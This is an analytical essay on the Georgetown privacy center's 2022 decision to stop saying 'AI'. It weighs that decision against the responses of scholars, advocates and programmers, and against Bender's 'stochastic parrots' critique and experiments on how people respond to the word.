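# Responses to the Georgetown privacy center's refusal to say "AI"

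## What the Georgetown center said in 2022 and what it says now

The Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law is a think tank in Washington that studies surveillance by governments and companies. According to its *About Us* page, it was founded in 2014 and its field is privacy and surveillance law. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, the center's executive director, Emily Tucker, announced in the essay *Artifice and Intelligence* (2022) that the center would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning" in its work. Few writers have replied to the center by name, but many have argued over whether having one word for all these technologies helps or hinders people's understanding of them, the question Tucker raised.

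Two groups who worry about AI have a stake in that question. AI ethics is research and advocacy mainly about present harms such as surveillance, discrimination and the exploitation of workers. The center and Tucker both belong to this group. Tucker spent ten years as a lawyer for grassroots groups fighting the surveillance of poor communities, according to Tech Policy Press's contributor page, *Emily Tucker*. AI safety is research on preventing serious accidents, misuse and loss of control as systems grow more capable. It includes alignment, which aims to make systems pursue what people intend. Both groups now argue mostly about large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots and agents, which are trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Tucker's essay does not mention them. Her examples are software for matching faces, labeling workers' emotions and predicting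 events.

### The argument of the 2022 statement

Tucker starts from *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the 1950 paper in which the mathematician Alan Turing described an "imitation game". An interrogator questions a person and a computer, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years the average interrogator would guess right no more than 70 percent of the time after five minutes of questions. Tucker thinks most readers are wrong to treat the game as a test of machine intelligence. Turing called the question "can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with the game. He also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

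According to Tucker, Turing's prediction about language came true, but his prediction about the game did not. In 2022 she saw no sign that computers were close to passing for people, a judgment that chatbots have since put in doubt. Journalists and scholars routinely use anthropomorphic language, which describes software as if it were a person. They write that machines judge, interpret, decide and learn. Tucker also suggests that Turing hoped for this change, though the lines she quotes show only that he expected it. Her argument doesn't depend on whether he hoped for it, because it is about why people started talking this way.

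Tucker attributes the spread of the term "AI" to marketing. She argues that technology companies sell products that owe their novelty to enormous processing power and the huge datasets that weak regulation let them gather, and that scientific discovery had little to do with it. She relies on a history by Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the technology industry, who wrote that companies rebranded machine learning as AI after the image-recognition program AlexNet appeared in 2012. Tucker's evidence is too weak to support her conclusion. Companies may well have spread the term through advertising and also have had real advances to advertise, and the history of how they branded the technology doesn't show how much it can do.

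Tucker then argues that vague language benefits companies and governments that want to consolidate power, because it discourages people from looking into the technology. Governments in particular want surveillance tools, and companies make those tools cheap and easy to buy through procurement procedures that escape democratic oversight. Whatever its scientific origins, she says, the phrase "artificial intelligence" now serves mainly to "obfuscate, alienate, and glamorize". Tucker thinks people risk losing their agency, as they do in science fiction, but she sees a different cause, since in her view computers are not "yet capable of anything similar to, let alone superior to, human intelligence". She sees the danger in corporate profit and political control, which both depend on people giving up the effort to know what their own minds can do.

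Tucker contrasts Turing with the novelist James Baldwin. In *Why I Stopped Hating Shakespeare*, Baldwin recalled that English had seemed to reflect none of his experience. He came to suspect that this was partly his own fault, because he had imitated the language and never really used it. He thought he might be able to make it express his experience if he had the stamina to put it, and himself, to that test. Tucker calls this the "Baldwin Test". She says Turing set aside the wish to tell the real thing from the imitation, while Baldwin was guided by it. The comparison is an odd fit for a decision to give up words, because Baldwin kept the language he distrusted and adapted it to his purposes. A writer could conclude from his essay that "AI" should be used better rather than retired.

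### The evidence about what the public believes

The statement's only research on public opinion comes from the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people think about social issues. In *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI*, Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues (2021) reported on 25 two-hour interviews with members of the American public. Tucker sorts most of the misconceptions they found into two groups: people do not know what "AI" is, and they assume it is smarter than they are.

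The interviews support the first of these well. People used "AI" for almost any impressive new technology. They thought of Alexa and Fitbit, but seldom of the algorithms behind Google's search results or their social media feeds. When asked about predictive algorithms, they talked about inputs and outputs and cared a great deal about whether the data was accurate, but paid little attention to the algorithm that people had designed to turn one into the other. Some treated prediction as a kind of fortune-telling. Conklin and colleagues also blamed the industry, which they said labels products as AI to attract investors.

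The findings are more mixed than Tucker's summary on whether people think AI is smarter than they are. Interviewees ranked AI above humans when they took intelligence to mean storing and retrieving information, but below humans when they took it to include creativity and feeling. One said that robots caring for children or the sick were as unrealistic as "a dress made of water". Interviewees did generally believe that technology is more accurate and less biased than people. So the deference that worries Tucker exists, but it depends on the task, and 25 interviews cannot show how common it is.

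FrameWorks also drew a different practical lesson, advising advocates to explain what they mean by "AI", give familiar as well as new examples, and repeat the definition often. Five years later, its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) still used the word. By then the institute had run survey experiments, focus groups and two rounds of 50 short interviews, in December 2022 and August 2024 (*Methods Supplement*, 2026). It recommends defining AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data, and only then adding that AI is not aware or conscious in the way humans are.

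In preliminary tests, the basic definition led people to reject the ideas that AI is always unbiased and that it is developing consciousness, but it did not, by itself, get them to see that AI can be biased. FrameWorks Institute warns that stressing the difference from human intelligence may even strengthen the belief that machines are objective. Describing the people who choose the data, write the programs and interpret the results worked better against the idea that AI runs without humans. This is very close to what Tucker wants writers to do, but every sample message in the brief contains the word "AI". The tests therefore show that writers can correct some misconceptions while keeping the word, but not whether dropping it would correct more.

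### The four rules

In place of the abandoned terms, Tucker offers four guidelines:

1. Be as specific as possible about what the technology is and how it works. "Face recognition uses artificial intelligence" becomes a sentence about companies using massive datasets to train algorithms to match images of faces.
2. State what is hidden. If a company sells software for reading workers' emotions and treats its method as a trade secret, the writer should tell the reader so, and should describe the software as "advertised as" having that ability.
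3. Name the company that makes or spreads the product.
4. Attribute agency to the people who build and use the technology, never to the technology. Tucker suggests "machine training" for "machine learning", because training sounds like something a person does with a machine.

Her example for the third rule is the most useful. She would replace "states use AI to verify the identities of people applying for unemployment benefits" with "states are contracting with a company called ID.me", and adds that ID.me does the checking with Amazon Rekognition, a face matching algorithm. Readers of the new sentence learn that a private contractor checks applicants' identities for the state, that a much larger company supplies the software, and that the software compares faces. An applicant wrongly rejected by the system would know where to complain.

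All of that improvement comes from the added facts, and a writer could call Rekognition "an AI face-matching system" without losing any of them. But the ban makes it harder to leave such facts out, because without one word for many different technologies, a writer has to find out which technology is involved before finishing the sentence. Tucker seems to see it this way too. She calls the abandoned terms "crutches" and the decision a "creative practice" meant to support intellectual discipline, and says she does not want to set up new taboos. She also says that the center does not know how dropping the terms will affect its thinking and writing, and that finding out is part of the purpose.

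She makes three claims, each of which could be true without the others. The first is that people who say "AI" hide how systems work. The second is that they hide who is responsible, by making a machine the subject of a sentence that should name a company or an official. Both claims are about writers and readers, and someone could test them much as FrameWorks tested its definitions. The third is that computers have nothing like human intelligence. New models could overturn only this third claim, and the four rules would still be as useful if they did, because even a very capable system has an owner and a method.

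### Gemini at Georgetown, and the center's practice since

The university itself uses the term "AI." On February 23, 2026, its interim president, Robert Groves, announced in *Generative AI at Georgetown* that faculty and staff would get access to Gemini, Google's chatbot, in early March and students shortly after. Groves uses "AI" and "generative AI" (software that produces text, images and the like) throughout without defining either. The Hoya, a student newspaper, reported that a second message that day, *Advancing Georgetown's Human-Centered Approach to AI*, set out new teaching plans, including an AI concentration for undergraduates and an AI requirement for MBA students. The interim dean of the Law Center, which houses the privacy center, co-signed that message, which mentions more than a dozen law courses on AI. The center has evidently not persuaded its host to drop the term, although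 it says the university does not fund its programmatic work.

The university's messages follow the four rules better than their use of the term "AI" would suggest. Groves names the product and the company. Georgetown University's guidelines on generative AI use the term but still assign responsibility to people, making members of the community "accountable for the work product or decisions resulting from their use of AI". Those people are the users, however, and Tucker wants the sentence to include the builders as well. The messages do worst on the rule about stating what is hidden. Groves promises "important safeguards" to keep Georgetown's data from being used to train AI models, but The Georgetown Voice's *Georgetown to offer generative AI tools to students, faculty* (2026) pointed out that the announcement did not specify any.

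Tucker wrote students an open letter after the university offered them Gemini. She mostly puts "AI" in quotation marks in the letter, but she writes "the AI industry" without them. The practice has loosened since 2022, when she said the center would stop using the term. The exception is understandable because "the AI industry" is what the industry calls itself, and a letter about Gemini has to connect with what students hear elsewhere. Quotation marks are still a weak substitute for the rules, because they show that the writer distrusts the word but don't explain how Gemini works.

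Some of the center's allies never adopted the practice. Since October 2025 the center has hosted the Library of Babel Group (2025), a collective resisting what it calls the co-optation of education by technology companies. The group's page doesn't use "AI" in its own wording and uses "algorithmic logics" instead. But to explain the group's purpose, the page refers readers to *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* (2025). The letter uses "GenAI" without quotation marks, which breaks Tucker's rule about the word, and describes GenAI itself as "corrosive" to the agency of students and teachers, which breaks her rule about agency.

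The center has kept closer to the promise in its own research, though that was probably easy. None of the titles on its list of publications contains "AI"; they refer to face recognition, automation and data. But the list includes *The Perpetual Line-Up*, a 2016 report on police face recognition, so the center was naming particular technologies in its titles well before Tucker's announcement. Much of its recent work, as the center describes it, concerns the government's collection of DNA from immigrants and US citizens, where there is little reason to use the term.

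A better test is *Whole Worker Surveillance*, which the center published on September 8, 2026. This illustrated booklet by Stevie Glaberson, Tucker and Tina Solki is about Whole Foods employees under Amazon's ownership. They write "surveillance tech" and "algorithmic control" where many writers would have written "AI in the workplace". They name Amazon repeatedly and use workers' accounts to identify particular tools, such as Project Sriracha, a program that schedules staff by expected productivity. Their own phrases are less exact. "Surveillance tech" covers cameras, scanners and scheduling software, so it is an umbrella term too. The sentence "algorithmic control fundamentally alters the character of the store" also gives a technology the active role that Tucker's fourth rule reserves for people. "AI" appears only in an employee's description of how the company now recruits: "Now we hire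 through an AI, Paradox."

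## Writers who argued for dropping the word "AI" and writers who kept it

Tucker offered her four rules to "anyone interested in joining us in this project", but hardly anyone answered her in print. Tech Policy Press published the essay on March 17, 2022. The Digital Government Hub, an online resource library, briefly summarizes her argument under the heading "Automation + AI". No published reply from 2022, favorable or hostile, seems to exist, though a newspaper or law review may have published one. Two later scholarly works cite her, one about how people talk about AI and one about military technology. Privacy advocates, programmers and philosophers have argued over the same question, but they did not name the center and were not replying to its decision.

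### Scholars who cite the center

In *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, Suchman (2023), an anthropologist of technology, asks why people argue about almost everything to do with AI except whether it is one thing. She cites Tucker's essay and gives a similar answer. She blames "a strategic vagueness that serves the interests of its promoters", in a passage that Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, highlighted on his blog. Journalists, officials and members of the public who are unsure what "AI" covers assume that others know. She defines the term as a label for the currently dominant techniques for extracting statistical correlations from large datasets, which work by adjusting parameters in response to feedback.

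The word "strategic" implies intent, which this explanation doesn't establish. If everyone assumes somebody else understands a term, it will stay vague whether or not any company wants it to, and promoters can benefit from confusion they never planned.

Suchman also warns that critics help keep the idea of AI in place when they argue over what AI does, and that the stability of the idea encourages further investment. Someone who complains that AI discriminates against job applicants, for example, disputes whether AI is fair but accepts that AI is a single thing and that it acts. The educators who called GenAI "corrosive" in their open letter are a good example of such critics. Tucker put most of the blame on corporate marketing, whereas Suchman also assigns some to the people protesting against the companies. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) make a similar argument about protesters in *What Do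 We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, without citing the center.

Suchman wants critics to look at where particular techniques operate, whose politics they serve and what effects they have. She doesn't deny that these techniques are spreading, and she keeps the word "AI" in her title. She supports the center's account of the problem more clearly than its ban on the word.

Vagueness alone is a poor reason to drop a word. Davies (2017) made this point in *The "Artificial Intelligence" Name is Doing Just Fine, Thank You*, five years before the center's announcement. He compared "AI" with "game", the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a word that people use perfectly well without a strict definition that fits every case. He also asked in which classes universities would teach machine learning and language processing if "AI" were meaningless. This answers the objection that "AI" has no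 definition well, but it is a weaker answer to Suchman, because people raise billions of dollars on public confusion about what "AI" means and not about what "game" means. Davies conceded that people abuse the term "AI" to sell things.

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) try to show that the term's vagueness does harm. They recommend Tucker's essay in a footnote as a "useful and succinct discussion" of how loosely people use the term, and they borrow her words in their conclusion to ask for definitions that "will support intellectual discipline". The team, mostly based in Hamburg, surveys what armed forces use or may soon use under the name of AI, from software that recommends targets to software that answers email.

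Two of the examples from Wood and colleagues turn raw intelligence into something an analyst can use. Clearview AI sells face recognition and says it has collected 10 billion images, 2 billion of them from Russian social media. It offered the system to Ukraine, probably for identifying the dead, screening people at checkpoints and spotting enemy combatants. The obvious dangers are false matches and lower accuracy for some ethnic groups. Primer sells software that picks out place names and weapons in intercepted Russian speech, then translates and summarizes what it finds. Wood and colleagues have few concerns there about bias based on appearance, but they worry that the software might flag a dialect expression as suspicious when it is harmless where the speaker lives.

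The differences grow as the survey moves away from intelligence work. Lavender, an Israeli military database, scores people as possible threats using phone records, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and recommends the highest scorers as targets. Wood and colleagues fear that such systems let officers hand over the decision about who might die. The danger with software that schedules aircraft maintenance is missing data. When an aircraft is lost in a catastrophic failure, its records are often lost too, so the software learns least about the worst failures. It is hard to think of a useful general objection to "military AI" that covers both systems.

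Wood and colleagues conclude that writers should say "large language model" or "computer vision system" and avoid "AI" as far as possible. They warn that otherwise people will assume every system has the problems of the whole class, and governments may write rules that are unworkable "or downright foolish". The survey supports Tucker's rule about being specific better than anything in her own essay does, but it shows only that the systems differ. Wood and colleagues name several papers that use "AI" loosely without tracing a particular mistake to that usage.

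They also keep using the word. They take their working definition from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who describes AI as an engineered system that can produce outputs for objectives set by people, learn from data and improve its own behavior. Throughout the paper they write "AI-DSS", for AI-enabled decision support systems. This is consistent with their request, which is to avoid the word only where possible. Decision support systems date from the 1970s, and engineers built the early ones from elaborate decision trees. The term "AI" distinguishes those from newer systems that developers train on large amounts of data.

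"Trained decision support systems" would mark the same difference, but it would be another general term. Wood and colleagues need some general term because they are making a point about a large class of systems. The center has made finding one harder for itself than they have, because it also gave up "machine learning", the usual name for what the newer systems have in common.

The definition requires a system to learn from data, but the paper's conclusion counts older, hand-coded "symbolic" programs as a kind of AI. This inconsistency probably helps the paper's case, because it shows that even people arguing against the word can't use it consistently for forty pages.

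A narrower term can have the same problem. Wood and colleagues write that large language models "do not have models of the world", so everything they produce is a fabrication, though many fabrications happen to be true. This contested claim covers every product built on such a model. But they approve of GAMECHANGER, which is also built on a large language model and searches the US Defense Department's policies, a collection more than a hundred times the length of *War and Peace*. They think it raises few concerns because staff use it mainly to find documents and much less to write them. So naming the technology isn't enough to show how risky a product is, and a writer who replaces "AI" with "large language model" still has to explain what people use the model for.

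### Advocates who want lawmakers to name systems

Two American advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Consumer Federation of America, think vague language is a reason that legislatures fail to regulate the technology at all. *Specific Terms for Specific Risks* (Williams and Winters, 2025), which the groups jointly published on October 1, 2025, calls "AI" a marketing term, as does the linguist Emily Bender (2026). Its argument is close to Tucker's, but it does not name her or the center.

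Williams and Winters describe how this confusion affects legislatures. None of that session's "AI bills" would have regulated everything that people call AI, but once a bill carries the label, its opponents can treat it as a vote on technological progress. A lawmaker who wants to stop landlords from setting rents by algorithm then has to answer the charge that the bill could hold back a cure for cancer. Lawmakers may also come to believe that they don't understand AI well enough to regulate any of it, which leaves companies to write their own rules. Williams and Winters give no example of a bill that failed because of this confusion, but they do point to House Republicans' failed attempt to stop states from regulating AI at all. A ban that broad would have been hard to draft without a word that covers everything.

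In place of one category they suggest three:

- Generative AI, which includes chatbots, image and voice generators, transcription tools and agents.
- Automated decision or recommendation systems, such as résumé scanners, health coverage algorithms, rental pricing software, license plate readers, spam filters and Google Maps.
- Biometric identification and recognition systems, which read fingerprints, irises, faces or emotions.

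The middle category has the same fault they find in "AI", because it groups spam filters with COMPAS, a program that rates the risk posed by people in the criminal justice system, and the two need different rules. Some of the sorting is also doubtful. The list describes ShotSpotter as predictive policing, but the product is best known for locating gunfire with microphones. One of the three categories also still has "AI" in its name.

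Williams and Winters propose "automated systems" for all three together, and acknowledge that it is an umbrella term. It is better than "AI" in that it doesn't imply intelligence, but worse in other ways. It is even broader, since an elevator is an automated system. "Automated" also suggests that the machine runs without anyone in charge, which is the impression Tucker's rule about agency was meant to prevent.

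Their proposals, however, depend little on whether people use the term "AI". They want laws that make it a crime to create or distribute fake intimate images of people without consent, that require developers to test decision systems for accuracy and bias before anyone uses or sells them, and that ban chatbots from conducting therapy. Each proposal addresses a specific use or harm, and a legislature could pass all three while its members kept saying "AI" in speeches. Their own comparison supports this. They observe that nobody applies the same rules to children's bicycles and commercial airplanes, although both are vehicles, and legislators wrote those separate rules without giving up the word "vehicle".

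Legislators also could not follow the center's rules exactly. A reporter can write that a state checks applicants through ID.me, but a law that regulated only ID.me would stop working as soon as the state hired a different contractor. Statutes need categories, and Williams and Winters usefully advise defining them by particular uses.

### Programmers who disagreed about explaining and renaming

*It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence* (Willison, 2024) is the best-known defense of the word. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, had tried to avoid "AI" and mostly wrote "LLMs" (large language models) in 2023. On January 7, 2024, he announced that he was giving up on avoiding it. He responds to the general complaint that these systems shouldn't be called AI because they aren't intelligent, and does not name Tucker or the center.

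Willison agreed that the systems are not intelligent in the way people are. But most readers didn't know what "LLM" meant, so he had to define it at the start of every article. Newer models also handled images, and some people had begun to call them "large multimodal models" instead. Readers recognized "AI", which had been the name of an academic field since the 1950s. He shared the critics' main worry, that people who think of science fiction will trust these systems with decisions that affect lives, but he doubted that refusing to say "AI" would do much to prevent it.

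The post annoyed people, and he apologized two days later. He had written that the argument against the word was not "a helpful contribution to the discussion", a remark he now called rude and unfair. In *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he accepted that there are many good arguments against the term. He had still decided to go along with the wider culture and spend his time helping people understand what the technology does and how it works. He said this was a personal decision and that his big mistake had been to imply that others should make it too.

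The second version of Willison's argument is much stronger than the first because he no longer has to show that "AI" is a good name, only that writers have limited time and readers have short attention spans. The center could accept both points and still disagree with him about how writers should use that time. Both sides want readers to know how the systems work, but Tucker expects that dropping the word will force writers to explain them, while Willison expects the familiar word to attract readers he can explain them to.

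In a comment that Willison added to his first post, the programmer Glyph Lefkowitz wrote that marketers and executives use "AI" because laypeople misunderstand it, with investors expecting enormous profits and customers expecting their problems to go away. But Lefkowitz thought that much of the deception was unintentional, because a company that insists on "LLMs" gets little reward for the effort when the press, the public and every competitor call the industry "AI". This explains why even honest firms use the word, which the charge that companies are vague on purpose does not explain by itself.

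Willison's remedy for the science fiction problem has aged badly. He suggested telling people that ChatGPT is AI but "not AGI" (artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence). He considered that statement indisputably accurate. But the systems have improved much since January 2024, and an explanation that depends on what they can't do needs constant revision.

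The next day, a developer raised a different problem in *Thoughts on "It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence"*, on Screaming At My Screen. He pointed out that people who don't know what an LLM is don't know what AGI is either, so writers have to explain whichever term they use. He found it easier to tell people to think of "a parakeet on steroids". He advised using precise terms with technical readers and accepting "AI" with everyone else, much as Germans ask for a "Tempo" when they want any brand of tissue. He also thought wide use would teach the public to expect nothing in particular from the word. That is hard to reconcile with his report that people new to ChatGPT hear "AI" and expect its answers to be true. The tissue comparison also leaves out the harm such a mistaken expectation can cause.

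Chris Krycho, another programmer, made the opposite choice to Willison's. In *Naming Policy*, he announced that he would write "large language models" and stop calling them AI. Like the center, he published the decision as a rule for his own writing, but he does not mention the center. He objects that "intelligence" is a metaphor that carries centuries of claims about human nature, many of them dubious, and that people who apply it to these machines often confuse themselves. Tucker has a similar concern, that careless talk about thinking machines stops people from asking what human thinking is.

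Krycho's policy is easier to keep than the center's because he is replacing "AI" for only one technology, which already has a name, while the center also has to describe face matching, scheduling software and emotion detection. He says that "LLM" works just fine, but "large language model" gives readers less information than the center's rules would require, because it leaves out who built the system, what data it learned from and who is using it on whom. How well the abbreviation works also depends on the readers. Programmers may know it already, although Willison, who also writes for programmers, found that too many of his readers did not.

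Writers who want a new name for the whole field have had less success. In *Research as Resistance* (2025), Sramek and Yatani, two researchers in Tokyo who study how people use computers, recommend renaming as a way for academics to resist hype. They take the idea from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who thought many of the algorithms would be better off "without the AI storytelling". Sramek and Yatani still write "generative AI" themselves.

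The science fiction writer Ted Chiang proposed replacing "AI" with "applied statistics", and Stefano Quintarelli coined SALAMI, for "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences". In *AI is not intelligent*, the philosopher David Gunkel objects that both terms describe machine learning and leave out the older symbolic programs. He prefers "cybernetics", the mathematician Norbert Wiener's name for the study of communication and control in animals and machines. The word makes no claim about intelligence, and its standard example is a thermostat, which regulates temperature without knowing what temperature is. But a word that covers thermostats and animals is broader than the one it would replace. Its history is also awkward, since John McCarthy said he coined "artificial intelligence" partly to get away from cybernetics and from having to argue with Wiener.

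None of this counts against Tucker, because she never proposed another name for the field. She wants writers to give a description each time, so she doesn't need a single substitute that covers everything. Descriptions take more words, and she anticipated this. Her rules allow writers to send readers to an outside source where a full explanation would interrupt the argument or exceed the center's expertise. That works in a research report but not in a headline, where Willison kept using "LLMs" before he gave up.

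## "Stochastic parrots" and "AI" as a marketing term

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" a year before Tucker's essay. The phrase describes how one kind of program works, whereas the center objected to a word that covers many kinds. The two criticisms are easy to confuse because Bender has also spent years arguing against the term "AI".

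### What the 2021 paper argued

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models were getting too big. They ran no new experiments and mostly collected criticisms that they and others had already made. The paper became famous partly because of what happened at Google, where several of them worked. According to *You Are Not a Parrot*, Weil's (2023) magazine profile of Bender, Google approved the paper and then told its employees to take their names off it. Timnit Gebru refused and lost her job in December 2020. Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team with her, signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" and lost her job two months later. Both consider it retaliation.

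Bender and colleagues first objected to the environmental harm of training ever larger language models. In 2019 the language model BERT had 340 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. By early 2021 Switch-C had 1.57 trillion. They cited an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, had released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which rising seas may cover by 2100, to suffer the environmental effects of ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones in their language, Dhivehi.

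Bender and colleagues also argued that more data does not mean more points of view. The developers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, collected its training text by following links posted on Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 percent were under 30. Filtering can make this worse. One widely used dataset left out every page containing any of about 400 "bad words", most of them about sex. This removed pornography, but also pages that gay and transgender people had written for each other. The researchers wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could document.

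"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" introduces the term while explaining why people take a language model's output for the words of someone who means them. It argues that understanding language takes more than decoding it, because a listener also works out what the speaker knows, believes and wants to get across. Readers do the same with a stranger's text, building a rough picture of the author and using it to interpret the words. They do this so automatically that they carry on when there is no author. A language model has learned only which words tend to go together, so on this view any meaning in its text comes from the reader. The paper calls such a model a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance) because it strings words together by probability and "without any reference to meaning".

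The practical danger is that no one is accountable for the text's content. Bender and colleagues gave the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after machine translation rendered his Arabic Facebook post, "good morning," as "attack them" in Hebrew. Someone might have checked the translation if it had been less fluent.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" has held up better in its claim about readers than in its claim about models. A year earlier, Bender and the linguist Alexander Koller had illustrated the models' lack of understanding with an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns to imitate one islander from statistics alone and fools the other, until she asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks. The octopus can't help because it knows nothing about bears or sticks. Today's chatbots have no experience of bears either, but they give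 usable answers to questions like this.

The Stanford computational linguist Christopher Manning told Weil that he favors a broader idea of meaning, in which a word's meaning is a description of the contexts where it appears. On that view, a program that learns the contexts learns at least some of the meaning. Bender can reply that a model can give a useful answer without understanding it. But if no answer could count as evidence of understanding, the parrot comparison no longer predicts what a model will fail at, and those predictions were much of its value as a warning.

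Training has changed too since 2021, when Bender and colleagues wrote that a model stitches text together "haphazardly". Developers now also adjust models using people's ratings of their answers, so the word fits less well. These changes don't weaken the point about readers, who are still tempted to imagine a person behind the text, probably more strongly now that models are more capable.

Four days after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Bender objected that people who say such things are devaluing themselves to match what the model can do. Tucker also worried about people underrating their own minds.

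### Why the parrot claim and the center's claim are separate

Tucker's objection to the term "AI" does not depend on whether language models understand the words they produce. Even if researchers proved that the models understand every word, Tucker's example sentence about states using AI to check benefit applicants would be a bad one, because it leaves out ID.me and Amazon. Agreeing on an exact definition of "AI" also would not rule out that language models are stochastic parrots.

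The two claims also cover different products. The parrot argument is about output that leads readers to imagine an author, so it doesn't apply to the center's best example, face matches from Amazon Rekognition. Bender and colleagues also didn't object to the word "AI" in the 2021 paper, and they wrote of "ethical AI development" in its conclusion.

The "stochastic parrots" critique and the critique of "AI" as a marketing term overlap only in Tucker's claim that computers have nothing like human intelligence. If language models do understand, both that claim and the "stochastic parrots" description are hard to defend.

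### The case that "AI" is a sales pitch

Bender's argument against the word "AI" doesn't come from the center. By Weil's account, she began challenging the word publicly around 2016, six years before Tucker's essay. Her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the fullest version of the argument and doesn't cite Tucker.

She starts with a 1955 grant proposal in which John McCarthy and three colleagues asked for money to spend two months of the next summer at Dartmouth College working on programming languages, artificial neurons, machines that improve themselves and several other problems. They needed a name that would cover all of these and appeal to a funder, and McCarthy chose "artificial intelligence". In the spring of 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders, preferred "complex information processing". Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat"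 vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026) quotes the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who thinks that name would have left "many fewer myths to contend with".

Bender also argues that "AI" is still used as a marketing term. People now apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play Go, translate, transcribe speech, recommend films, match faces and write text. She says these are separate systems, each built for its own purpose, but the shared name makes them look like a single system that learns as flexibly as a person.

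Bender's objection to "AI" as a marketing term rests partly on the 2021 argument about readers. She recalls ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966 that imitated a psychotherapist using simple rules, such as swapping "I" and "you" and turning statements into questions. Weizenbaum was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Chatbots have the same effect on far more people, and Bender argues that calling everything "AI" lets salespeople use that effect to sell products that don't produce language.

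Bender gave an example in *Calling All Mad Scientists* (2025), a newsletter addressed to scientists. A university had announced that a professor was using AI to improve hearing aids. In the same weeks, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, planned to rewrite the Social Security Administration's software in months, a job scheduled to take five years under an earlier plan. Sources expected the rewrite to need generative AI. Bender suggested that someone who reads both stories will find the second more believable because of the first, although the two technologies have almost nothing in common. This is plausible and the most original part of her argument, but she offers no evidence that the first story affects readers this way.

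Meredith Whittaker's history, which Tucker relied on, starts much later than Bender's, with the rebranding of machine learning after 2012, but the two are consistent. Bender describes "AI winters", periods when disappointed funders withdrew and researchers continued much the same work under narrower names. So the label falls out of use after failures and returns after successes, as it seems to have done after 2012.

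In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna also attack the idea that the machine does the work by itself, writing that "AI is always people". Workers label the training data, rate the answers and sometimes run the supposedly automatic system, as workers in India did for Amazon's "just walk out" shops. In *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, the science writer John Horgan recalls being impressed by a driverless Waymo taxi before he learned that people supervise the cars remotely. These cases support Tucker's rule about attributing agency to people, but they are weaker evidence against the term "AI", since the phrase "just walk out" hid the workers without mentioning AI.

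### Experiments on wording

Computer scientists have worried about misleading names for half a century. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) quote Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about a researcher who calls part of his program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott thought the researcher should call it "G0034" and see whether he could still convince anyone that it understood something. Researchers have only recently begun to test how such names affect the public.

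Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test of the word itself in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*. They gave each of 397 people, most of them British, one of ten terms, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" and "sophisticated statistical model", with no further description. People rated "artificial intelligence" as more humanlike than most of the other terms, and as more competent than "algorithm", "machine learning" or "automated system", though not clearly more competent than "computer". So far, these results support Tucker and Bender.

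But the term made no significant difference when the same people judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with humans made people lump all the terms together as "not a human". It is also possible that the word affects people's vague impressions but matters little once they think about a particular job.

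Their second experiment, with 622 people, is more awkward for the center. Participants read about a worker called Chris, who was either assigned machinery to check or evaluated from recordings of his calls with customers. Some read that "artificial intelligence" made the decision, and others read "algorithm", "robot", another technical term or "a manager". Overall, people trusted the "algorithm" and the "sophisticated statistical model" more than the "artificial intelligence", and thought them fairer. The terms made no difference on a longer questionnaire about whether the procedure was just.

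In the study by Langer and colleagues, the term "AI" made people warier of machines, whereas Tucker fears it makes people defer to them. The center's booklet on Whole Foods replaced "AI" with phrases like "algorithmic control", and these results suggest that a word like "algorithm" might make the monitoring of workers sound a little fairer. The study predates ChatGPT, so attitudes may have shifted since. Bender and Inie mention research, apparently this study, in which people associated "AI" with high competence, but they leave out the results on trust.

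Other experiments have tested product descriptions rather than the word "AI". *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), by Inie, Druga and colleagues including Bender, cites Tucker's essay as part of the reason for the study. The team invented eight pairs of products, such as two legal advice systems, and described each product both with and without anthropomorphic language. Each of 954 participants saw one product of a pair described each way and chose which to trust. When choosing for themselves, they picked the product with the anthropomorphic description 51 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from chance.

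Participants slightly preferred pitches in which the product "knows" or "believes" things. This preference came almost entirely from the first of two rounds, and may have had more to do with the products, recommendation systems and personal assistants, than with the wording. Participants who explained their choices often mentioned the stakes, and one would sooner trust AI "to transport goods than people".

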